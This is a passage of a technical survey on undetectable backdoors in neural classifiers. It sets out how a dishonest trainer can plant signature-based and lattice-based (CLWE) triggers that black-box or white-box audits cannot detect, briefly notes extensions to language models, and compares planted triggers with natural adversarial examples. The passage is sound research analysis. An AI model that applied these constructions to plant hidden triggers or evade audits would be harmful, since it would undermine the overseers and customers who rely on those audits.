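The signature construction is easiest to understand through a simpler version without cryptography. The trainer divides the coordinates of the input into $n$ groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" at random for each group. The altered network counts the non-negative coordinates in each group. If every count matches the trainer's choice for its group, the network returns the sign of one reserved coordinate as its label. Otherwise it returns the original network's label.

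Any particular input passes this check with probability $2^{-n}$. For $n = 100$ that is about $10^{-30}$, so a customer who tests the network on ordinary data has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. Someone who knows the secret choices can make any input pass by reversing the sign of at most one coordinate in each group, then use the reserved coordinate to choose the label. But anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can find the secret choices.

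A digital signature stops observers from learning the secret from triggered inputs. The trainer generates a secret signing key, which serves as the backdoor key, and a public verification key, which goes into the model. Each input of $d$ bits has three parts: a long part $u$, a single bit $c$, and a block $\sigma$ with room for an $n$-bit signature. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

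$$\tilde{h}(u, c, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^c & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (u, c), \\ h(u, c, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To force a label on an input, the key holder sets $c$ to the desired value, signs the pair $(u, c)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits and leaves $u$ unchanged. With 512-bit signatures, about half the bits in $\sigma$ are already correct by chance, so a typical trigger flips about 256 bits.

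Black-box undetectability follows from the difficulty of forging signatures. The classifiers $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ can give different labels only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who submitted such an input without the key would have forged a signature, which an efficient algorithm can do with only negligible probability. Except with that probability, the tester sees the same answers from $\tilde{h}$ as from $h$. The same reasoning shows that the backdoor does not noticeably reduce accuracy. If $\tilde{h}$ made noticeably more mistakes than $h$ on the bank's customer records, a noticeable fraction of those records would contain valid signatures, and anyone could forge a signature by drawing records at random.

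The trainer can add the check to any classifier $h$ without access to the training data, because the argument does not depend on how $h$ works or what it has learned. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist.

The backdoor is also non-replicable. Suppose a rival without the key obtains triggered versions of many inputs, even ones the rival chose, and then produces a new adversarial example $x'$. If $x'$ contains a valid signature, the rival has forged one. (The proof requires a slightly stronger type of signature, for which even a second signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery.) If $x'$ contains no valid signature, $\tilde{h}$ gives it the same label as $h$ would, so $x'$ exploits a weakness that the original model already had.

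The last step is to show that the triggered inputs did not help the rival find that older weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the rival could generate a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model and sign any number of practice inputs. The attack would work as well with these as with genuine triggered inputs, so the genuine ones add nothing. Non-replicability therefore means that seeing triggered inputs does not help outsiders find adversarial examples. They may still find some without that help, because $h$ may have plenty of its own.

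Someone who can read the model's code, however, can see the verification procedure and the public key, which reveal that the model has a backdoor. Even then, they cannot use the backdoor or find a single input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ disagree. A neural network can carry out any verification procedure, and four layers are enough for certain lattice-based signatures, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that the resulting network would be indistinguishable from an ordinary trained one. They leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

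### A key hidden in random weights

The white-box construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, and its label for an input $x$ is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each cosine term is a "feature" of the input. The training algorithm draws each vector $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each shift $b_i$ at random. It then fits only the output weights $w_i$, using any method for training a linear classifier.

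The backdoor exploits the fact that $\cos(2\pi t)$ repeats whenever $t$ grows by 1 and changes sign whenever $t$ grows by one half. Suppose that the trainer knows a vector $k$ for which every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then gives

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+k\rangle + b_i)\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

for every $i$. All the features change sign together, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are, and the label flips.

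For example, a feature with $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.10$ has the value $\cos(36°) \approx 0.81$. If $\langle g_i, k\rangle = 7.5$, adding $k$ to $x$ raises the sum to 7.60 and changes the feature to $-0.81$. A second feature with $\langle g_j, k\rangle = -3.5$ would also flip sign. The whole-number parts differ between features but don't affect the cosine.

When the network has many more features than its input has coordinates, honest Gaussian vectors $g_i$ almost never allow such a $k$. The trainer therefore has to draw vectors that line up with a secret but still look Gaussian. Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) provides them. A CLWE sample is a pair $(y, z)$ in which $y$ is a standard Gaussian vector and

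$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta^2).$$

The secret $s$ is a vector of length 1. The number $\gamma$ determines how quickly the pattern repeats in the direction of $s$, $e$ is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. If $\gamma\langle y, s\rangle = 7.49$ and $e = 0.02$, then $z = 0.51$. The CLWE problem is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of $y$. The hardness result requires $\gamma$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{d}$ and the error to be no smaller than the inverse of some polynomial.

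A trainer can turn such pairs into weights by keeping only those with $z$ close to one half and then discarding $z$. The remaining vectors satisfy $\langle y, \gamma s\rangle \approx \tfrac12$ up to a whole number, so $k = \gamma s$ is the key. These vectors are the Gaussian pancakes of the background section, with stripes $1/\gamma$ apart. If $z$ were random, it would carry no information about $y$, and the same filter would leave ordinary Gaussian vectors. A test that could tell the two sets of vectors apart would therefore solve CLWE.

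The random errors make the sign flips approximate. If $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is 7.51 instead of 7.5, the feature in the example becomes $-0.77$ instead of $-0.81$. Deviations of this size matter only for inputs whose total score is very close to zero.

White-box undetectability now follows from how the network is trained. Anyone given a set of vectors of unknown origin can fit the output weights in the usual way and obtain a complete network. If an efficient test could recognise backdoored networks, applying it to this network would reveal which distribution the vectors came from. The guarantee holds even if the tester also sees the training data and the random numbers the trainer reports having used. It covers every method of fitting the output weights, including those designed to make linear classifiers robust.

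The secret direction can involve only $n = d^{\epsilon}$ of the $d$ coordinates. The key then changes only those $n$ coordinates, and its length is of order $\sqrt{n}$. For an input with a million coordinates and $\epsilon = 1/3$, the key changes 100 coordinates and has a length of at least about 10, while the input has a length of about 1,000. Finding the key remains hard in theory, because an algorithm that is polynomial in $d$ is also polynomial in $n$. In practice a shorter key is easier to find, because the difficulty depends on $n$, and researchers can already find short vectors in lattices of 100 dimensions.

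The formula also implies that an honestly trained network of this kind is unstable over the distance that the key covers. A step of length 10 in an arbitrary direction moves $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ up or down by about 10, by a different amount for each feature. The fractional parts are then practically random, so the new score is unrelated to the old one and the label changes about half the time. The key makes the label change reliably, which gives the trainer control over the output of a network that was already fragile at this scale.

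The key is easy to steal. The trigger adds the same vector $k$ to every input, so an observer who has one input before and after the change can subtract to obtain $k$, then trigger the backdoor on any other input. Knowing $k$ also makes it easy to compute all the products $\langle g_i, k\rangle$, see that they cluster around half-integers, and conclude that somebody tampered with the weights. A signature does not leak in this way because it is valid for only one message.

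Another limitation is that the first layer keeps the random weights the trainer drew. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the initial weights can survive such training and remain undetectable.

They outline a similar construction for a hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The trainer draws the weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution with extra variance along a secret direction $v$ that has only a few nonzero coordinates. Moving an input along $v$ spreads out the numbers that enter the hidden units, and this raises the average output because the units discard only the negative side. (For Gaussian numbers, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises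 the average ReLU output from about 0.40 to 0.80.) The key holder can use this effect to push up the network's score. Undetectability rests on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, the problem of distinguishing samples from

$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta vv^{\top}),$$

where $\theta$ is the amount of extra variance along the unknown direction.

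### Four differences from natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that backdoors differ in kind from natural adversarial examples, and they cite four differences. The two constructions do not support these differences equally well.

A backdoor can create adversarial examples in a model that would have none if trained honestly. The signature construction shows this directly. Even if the honest model $h$ is perfectly robust, the backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ has an adversarial example near every input, so none of these examples comes from a fragility in $h$. The random-features construction is weaker evidence, because an honest network of that type is not robust over the distance that the key moves an input. Both constructions still show that a backdoor need not exploit a flaw in the learning method. A better training algorithm could in principle remove natural adversarial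 examples, but it would not protect against a dishonest trainer.

*The attacker needs a key.* Following gradients can produce adversarial examples in ordinary networks, but it does not help an attacker find a valid signature. In the random-features construction, the key stays secret only until the first triggered input becomes known. A backdoored model can also have ordinary adversarial examples, because adding a signature check to a vulnerable classifier does not make it robust. A successful attack by someone without the key is therefore not evidence for or against a backdoor.

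A proof that the trainer ran the prescribed program on the prescribed data would expose the signature backdoor, because that program does not add a verification procedure to the model. It would not expose the random-features backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers were truly random. Even then, it would not rule out natural adversarial examples, because honest training produces them.

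*The perturbation is smaller.* The advantage of $d^{\epsilon}$ over $\sqrt{d}$ appears only for large inputs. In the earlier example of 10,000-bit strings, 300 flips were nearly always enough to reach a natural error, and inserting a 512-bit signature takes about 256. For million-bit strings, the natural figure grows tenfold to 3,000, while the signature still takes about 256.

The comparison also depends on how one measures a change. The $\sqrt{d}$ figure is a number of flipped bits, whereas the corresponding theorem for inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates uses Euclidean length. If a classifier errs on 1% of such inputs, then at least 99% of them lie within a distance of about 4.7 of an error, however large $d$ is. The random-features key in the example above has a length of at least about 10, so the natural perturbation is smaller by this measure. Theorems about untampered random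 networks also show that natural adversarial examples exist at short Euclidean distances. The fourth difference is therefore the least certain on the list.

### Some tasks and every task

The backdoor theorems and the hardness theorems both end with a classifier that has adversarial examples, and they can even share an assumption. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues showed in 2021 that CLWE implies a result like that of Bubeck and colleagues, in which every efficient learner fails to be robust. But the two kinds of theorem make different claims:

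- **Hardness:** for *some* task, *every* efficient learner produces a classifier with adversarial examples.
- **Backdoors:** for *every* task, *some* dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with adversarial examples that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest one.

Explaining natural vulnerability would require a theorem about honest learners on natural tasks, and combining the existing hardness and backdoor theorems does not give one. Hardness theorems apply to honest learners, but only on tasks constructed for the purpose. Backdoor theorems apply to every task, including those involving photographs and loan applications, at least with black-box undetectability, but only because a dishonest trainer is free to add the weakness.

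Computational undetectability guarantees that honest and backdoored networks agree on every property that an efficient algorithm can check. The existence of a secret vector $k$ is not such a property, so honest networks need not have the same hidden weakness. A random-features network with enough units almost certainly has no such vector unless the trainer planted one. Only a stronger guarantee, such as statistical undetectability, could show that honest networks share the weakness.

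The CLWE backdoor therefore supports claim (c), about the limits of audits, but not claim (b), that honest networks contain the same weaknesses. It also does not support claim (a), that computational hardness causes natural vulnerability, because hardness in the backdoor prevents a customer from noticing the weakness, whereas in claim (a) it prevents a learner from avoiding one.

### Extensions to deeper networks

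Proofs of this kind are easier for random-features networks because the distribution of their first-layer weights is known exactly when the trainer is honest. The weights of a deep network after ordinary training follow no distribution that anyone can write down, so there is no obvious standard against which to prove that a backdoored network is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. Later work has obtained white-box guarantees for deeper networks by choosing a different standard.

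In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and in language models, provided that indistinguishability obfuscation and other standard cryptographic tools exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. In their theorem, even the honest model must contain obfuscated circuits, so the result is most relevant to a market in which sellers routinely obfuscate their models, for example to protect trade secrets. A customer who expected ordinary trained weights could object to the obfuscation itself, without having to determine whether it hid a backdoor.

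In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) regard this kind of obfuscation as impractical and instead prove a white-box guarantee for modern image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. The "clean" model in their theorem is a trained classifier with random noise added to its weights, rather than one produced by ordinary training. They justify this choice by arguing that the noise is harmless. If the original classifier separates the classes confidently enough, the noisy copy gives the same labels, so a sound detector should not reject it.

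That argument is reasonable for a detector that must accept every harmless model. It does not show that a backdoored network looks like one that came straight from training. A customer could be stricter and refuse any model whose weights contain unexplained noise, though this would also turn away some harmless models. The theorem does not rule out an efficient test for such noise.

### How secure the assumptions are

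The signature backdoor is the least exposed to advances in cryptanalysis. If an attack broke one signature scheme, a trainer could switch to another. The theorem would stop applying only if no one-way functions existed.

The hardness of sparse PCA is a more specific assumption. The evidence for it comes largely from the planted clique problem. In a network of $n$ people, each pair knows each other with probability one half. Someone may also have chosen $k$ of these people and introduced them all to one another, and the task is to tell whether this has happened. Among 10,000 people, chance alone rarely produces a group of more than about two dozen who all know each other, so checking every group would reveal a planted group of 60. But researchers know of no efficient method when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 in this example.

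Planted clique is easier than the lattice problems are believed to be. An algorithm can find the group by checking every set of roughly $2\log_2 n$ people and extending the ones that fit. This takes about $n^{2\log_2 n}$ steps, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. The form of the sparse PCA assumption that Choudhary and colleagues use is also weaker than the usual cryptographic standard. Under it, a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows but need not become negligible, so the assumption does not rule out a test with a small advantage.

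CLWE has stronger support. Two groups, one of them Bubeck and colleagues, had proved that statistical query algorithms need more than polynomially many queries to solve closely related problems before anyone connected CLWE to cryptography. Bruna and colleagues then showed that CLWE is at least as hard as two standard problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points that can be reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of a few given vectors. For instance, the vectors $(17, 4)$ and $(13, 3)$ generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates. The shortest nonzero vector in this lattice has length 1, although both of the given vectors are longer than 13. Finding a shortest nonzero vector is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

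The two lattice problems allow approximate answers. One is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector is shorter than some length $\ell$ or at least $\alpha\ell$, where $\alpha$ is a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. The other is to find a full set of independent vectors that are each at most $\alpha$ times longer than necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both problems on every lattice. The assumption has to cover quantum algorithms because the proof that links CLWE to lattices uses one. An efficient test for the backdoor, even one that runs on an ordinary computer, would therefore yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

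This makes quantum attacks on lattices relevant to the backdoor. The AI company Anthropic published one on November 30, 2026, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed it the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain problems about module lattices, which have additional algebraic structure, in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of structured components, the running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected the difficulty to grow much faster.

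According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, designers use structured lattices because they make encryption more efficient. The most practical earlier attacks made essentially no use of this structure, whereas the new algorithm exploits it and has no advantage on a generic lattice.

The attack does not apply to the lattice problems behind CLWE, because they concern arbitrary lattices. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm works on *every* lattice, which can be true even if a fast algorithm exists for one special family. Similarly, finding a factor of an even number is easy even if factoring is hard in general. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on those that use either structured or unstructured lattices.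 Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of the unstructured systems. CIRG treats all this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. The panel also mentions separate classical attacks that are slightly faster than exponential, but those too apply to structured lattices.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), stated on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Several of these standards use module lattices, so the statement concerns systems closer to the attack than CLWE is. By contrast, an efficient quantum algorithm for arbitrary lattices would remove the main reason to believe that CLWE is hard, and with it the proof that the random-features backdoor is undetectable. Someone would still have to turn the algorithm into a working test for backdoored networks.

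## Proofs about networks with untampered random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues claim that a backdoor key moves an input less far than a natural adversarial example does. Checking this requires knowing how close natural adversarial examples are to the original inputs. For networks whose weights come straight from an untampered random number generator, there are proofs that almost every input has adversarial examples very close to it. Anyone who can compute a gradient can find these examples, and the proofs require no cryptographic assumption.

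A network with random weights has not learned a task, so an adversarial example for it is a nearby input that it gives the opposite label. These networks are still informative because training usually starts from random weights.

### Near-linearity around an input

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

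$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

whose sign is the label. The network has $k$ hidden units. Each weight vector $w_\ell$ is Gaussian with variance $1/d$ per coordinate, so its length is about 1, and each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The function $\psi$ is the activation, such as the ReLU or a smooth curve. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for $d = 10{,}000$.

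For a smooth activation, the proof combines three facts that hold with high probability:

- The output $|f(x)|$ is at most of constant size, because the random signs $a_\ell$ make most of the sum cancel.
- The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ also has a length of constant size.
- Over a distance $r$, the gradient changes by at most about $r/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The last fact makes the network nearly linear. The curvature of $f$ in a given direction is a sum of $k$ terms with random signs, each containing the square of a number of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$. These terms mostly cancel, and even in the worst direction the total is about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

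The gradient step from the linear example therefore brings the output close to zero:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \approx 1 = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Because the network is not exactly linear, the step changes the output by slightly more or less than the attacker intended. Bubeck and colleagues show that if the attacker aims to change the output by $\eta$, the error is at most $|\eta|$ times the relative change of the gradient along the step.

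Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $f(x) = 1$ and the gradient has length 1. The attacker aims to change the output by $-1.1$, which takes a step of length 1.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gradient changes by at most $1.1/100 = 0.011$ during the step, so the error is at most about 0.012. The new output lies between $-0.112$ and $-0.088$, so the label flips.

The ReLU needs a different argument, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient can change abruptly. The size of the change depends on how many units switch on or off during the step. A step of length 1 at right angles to an input of length 100 turns the input by about 0.01 radians, and a random unit switches with probability $0.01/\pi$, or about 0.3%. Because the switched units have random signs, they change the gradient by only about 8% of its length. The proof has to bound this change for all directions at once, and for this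 it assumes that the number of units is somewhat larger than $d$ but less than exponential in a power of $d$. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), later work removed all restrictions on the width.

Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU networks, the attacker can replace the gradient with the vector $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, which is the same for every input $x$. The key in the random-features backdoor is also a single vector that works on every input, but for the honest ReLU network, anyone who has the weights can compute the vector.

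### Deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem covers ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. The attacker follows the gradient continuously instead of taking a single step.

This proof requires a weaker condition than near-linearity. Near a typical input, the output is at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$, and the gradient's norm stays above some positive constant throughout a ball whose radius is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log d}$. An attacker using gradient descent on the input can therefore make the output cross zero before leaving the ball. Switching off a unit removes a column from a weight matrix, but very few units switch off within the ball. A random matrix that maps many coordinates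 to few still reaches every output direction after losing a constant fraction of its columns, so the gradient cannot become short.

The theorem holds for every distribution of inputs. Fawzi and colleagues, by contrast, argue from the way the inputs are distributed that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham consider the interesting tasks to be those for which a robust classifier exists, since people seem to solve such tasks without being fooled. Their result covers these tasks too, because it derives the fragility from the network.

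Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, without requiring the layers to shrink. It is enough that the width of each layer is polynomial in that of every other. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now a small number, not a step), a gradient step flips the label of a given input, and its length satisfies

$$\frac{\text{step length}}{\|x\|} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

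The constant $c$ grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee is weak for deep networks. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of $d$. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives almost every input the same label.

Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist when the first layer is a random convolution and the activations are S-shaped, regardless of which layers follow. The distance in this theorem is $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ counts only the numbers at one position. For an input with 1,024 positions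 and 64 numbers at each, that is an eighth of the input's length. The proof does not show how to find the examples.

Daniely and Mehalel fixed both problems in February 2026. They proved that if no coordinate of the input exceeds 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length flips the label with probability at least 95%. When most coordinates are not close to zero, the step's length is the input's length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, ignoring constant factors. In the example, the step shrinks from 1/8 to 1/256 of the input's length.

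Convolutional networks were harder to analyze because a convolution reuses its weights. A layer therefore contains far fewer random numbers than a fully connected layer of the same size, and the usual estimates for random matrices are too weak. Daniely and Mehalel decompose the input into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, and each piece is small enough for the usual estimates to work. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation. The last condition excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

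One should not expect adversarial perturbations much smaller than order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, because flipping the label of a linear function with random weights almost always requires a step of that size.

### The sizes of natural and planted perturbations

These theorems let us test the fourth difference, that backdoor perturbations are smaller than natural ones. The figure of $\sqrt{d}$ for natural perturbations makes sense as a number of changed coordinates, as in the theorem about bit strings, but not as a Euclidean length, because at $d = 10{,}000$ a perturbation of length 100 would be as long as the input itself.

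In the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the key changes $d^{1/c}$ coordinates and has Euclidean length $2d^{1/(2c)}$, where $c$ is a whole number that the trainer chooses. With $c = 4$, the key changes 10 coordinates and has a length of about 6.3, so each affected coordinate changes by about 2.

| Perturbation for $d = 10{,}000$ | Changed coordinates | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| General bound for strings of bits | order of 100 | order of 10 |
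| Gradient step in a random network | nearly all 10,000 | about 1 |
| Key of the random-features backdoor | 10 | about 6.3 |

The claimed ordering holds for the number of changed coordinates but reverses for Euclidean length and for the largest change to a single coordinate, which is the measure most experiments use. The gradient step changes a typical coordinate by 0.01, while the key changes ten coordinates by about 2 each.

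The coordinate count also favours the key less than it seems to, because the general bound gives a number of changes that is enough for any classifier, and a particular classifier may need fewer. Adi Shamir and colleagues had proved that changing a few coordinates flips the label for many ReLU networks. Daniely and Schacham object that the changes may have to be implausibly large. Their example is a linear classifier with weights of size at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, a score of at least 1, and inputs between $-1$ and 1. For $d = 10{,}000$, each weight is at most 0.01, so an attacker who changes only ten coordinates must move them by at least 10 on average, far outside the permitted range. Since no coordinate can move by more than 2, an attack that stays within the range must change at least 50 of them.

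That count assumes that all weights are the same size, but Gaussian weights vary, and an attacker can choose the most influential coordinates. If every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, the weights have standard deviation 0.01 and the score is 1, then reversing about 16 of these coordinates is enough. The key's 10 flips are still fewer, and the gap widens as $d$ grows, but at this size it is modest. The signature backdoor flips about 256 bits for a 512-bit signature, far more than 16.

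### Outsiders who do better than the key holder

The perturbation lengths in the table are not directly comparable because the networks' weights have different scales. The weights in a random-features network have variance 1 per coordinate, whereas those in the theorems above have variance $1/d$. At $d = 10{,}000$, a step of length 1 changes a hidden unit's input by about 0.01 in the random network of Bubeck and colleagues, but by about 1 in the random-features network, which is a full period of the cosine. A fairer test is what an outsider can do in the same network that contains the backdoor.

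Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the CLWE construction, an efficient attacker without the key can find better adversarial examples than the key holder. Backdoor strength, which measures how much better the key holder's examples are than such an attacker's, is therefore below one. They credit this finding to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, and point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what an attacker could do without the key.

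The instability of honest random-features networks, described in the previous section, shows one way this can happen. Adding 1 to a single coordinate changes each $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by a different Gaussian number with standard deviation 1, which scrambles the cosines enough to change the label about half the time. An outsider who tries ten coordinates one after another therefore fails on only about one input in a thousand. The successful change moves one coordinate by 1, while the key moves ten coordinates by about 2 each.

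Scaling the inputs down does not make the key a small change. A random-features network can generalise only if similar inputs produce similar features, and for weights of this size, similar inputs must be well under 1 apart. A change of 1 in a single coordinate would be large on that scale, and a key of length 6.3 would be larger still.

The key still has some practical advantages, since it works on the first attempt and its holder can use it without querying the model or seeing the weights. The proof that no efficient test can detect the tampering also holds. But the construction does not let its maker exploit a kind of fragility that others cannot.

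### From random weights to trained ones

These results don't yet explain why networks in use are fragile, because training changes the weights. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear during training and are fragile for that reason. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 784-pixel images scaled to length 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d} = 1$. For most of the 1,000 examples they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

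But near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on single-step adversarial examples become fairly resistant to single-step attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step ones.

A more direct approach is to ask which network results from training. A large network can usually label its training examples correctly in many ways, and gradient methods favour some of these even though nobody programs them to. Researchers call this preference implicit bias. They generally regard it as beneficial, because it seems to be one reason large networks work well on new data.

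Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that the same bias can lead to fragility. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on either of two standard loss functions (the logistic and the exponential loss). Earlier work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, describes where this process ends. Once the network labels all training examples correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of its weight vector $\theta$ converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for

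$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } (x_i, y_i).$$

Roughly, training favors small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier without a bias term, these weights are also the most robust. A score of 1 with weight vector $w$ puts an example at distance $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so smaller weights mean a larger distance. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with robustness.

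Two hand-built networks show how. Let $d = 10{,}000$, and take 3,000 training examples of length 100, all at right angles to one another, half positive and half negative.

The robust network has one hidden unit per example. Unit $j$ has weight vector $2x_j/d$, constant term $-1$ and output weight $y_j$. On the unit's own example, the input to its ReLU is $2 - 1 = 1$. On every other example the input is $-1$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network gives every example the right score. A perturbation of length 25 changes the input to each ReLU by at most 0.5, which is too little to flip any label.

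The fragile network has two hidden units. One has as its weight vector the sum of all positive examples divided by $d$, the other the corresponding sum of negative examples, and their output weights are $+1$ and $-1$. A positive example gives 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second, so this network also scores every example correctly. But an attacker can subtract a small multiple of

$$\sum_i y_i x_i$$

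from a positive example, or add it to a negative one. Each of the 3,000 training examples contributes a little to the direction, and a step of length about 1.8 brings the score to zero.

The minimisation strongly favours the fragile network. Half the sum of squared weights is about 0.8 for the fragile network and about 3,000 for the robust one, after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to make the sum as small as possible without changing the function. Most of the robust network's total comes from the constant terms that keep each unit inactive on other examples.

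Vardi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every network that satisfies the optimality conditions is fragile at every training example. For $m$ examples, evenly divided between the classes, the perturbation has a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which matches the 1.8 above up to a constant. The result holds for any width and any starting weights. The same vector, apart from its sign, works on every example. It depends only on the data, so it also works on every network that training could reach. This agrees with observations that one perturbation can fool a real network on many inputs and that an attack on one network often works on others.

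The main restriction is that the number of training examples may not exceed about $d/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest inner product between two of them. For orthogonal examples in 10,000 dimensions, the limit is about 3,300. Randomly chosen examples are not quite orthogonal, so the theorem allows only about $\sqrt{d}$ of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. The perturbation also grows to about $d^{1/4}$, which is still much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large. In experiments with far more examples than dimensions, the same small perturbation still changed almost all the labels, and making the network wider did not help. The theorem covers only the training examples, not the new inputs that users care about.

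Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions for data that form clusters. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud around a centre of length $\sqrt{d}$, all its points have the same label, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. The training set can be any size above a minimum slightly larger than the number of clusters, which is roughly enough to include every cluster at least once.

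Gradient flow then reaches a network that labels new examples correctly with high probability, even if it has many more weights than training examples. But a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ flips the labels it gives those examples, although some other network of the same type would withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. Frei and colleagues derive both the accuracy and the fragility from the same optimality conditions, so the same bias causes both in this setting. Again, one perturbation works across inputs and across trained networks.

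### No hard problem behind the fragility

In these settings, fragility does not come from computational hardness. Copying each training input into one hidden unit produces the robust network in the example and takes a single pass through the data. For clustered data, two examples from the same cluster typically have an inner product close to $d$, while those from different clusters have a much smaller one, so simply comparing pairs recovers the clusters. Gradient flow could in principle have reached a robust solution, but it is biased toward one with smaller weights.

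Claim (a), that computational hardness causes natural vulnerability, is therefore not needed to explain why an accurate, untampered network is fragile. Of the four hypotheses that Bubeck and colleagues set out in 2018, these results best fit the last, that an efficient robust method exists but current practice does not use it. The results do not rule out a role for hardness on other tasks.

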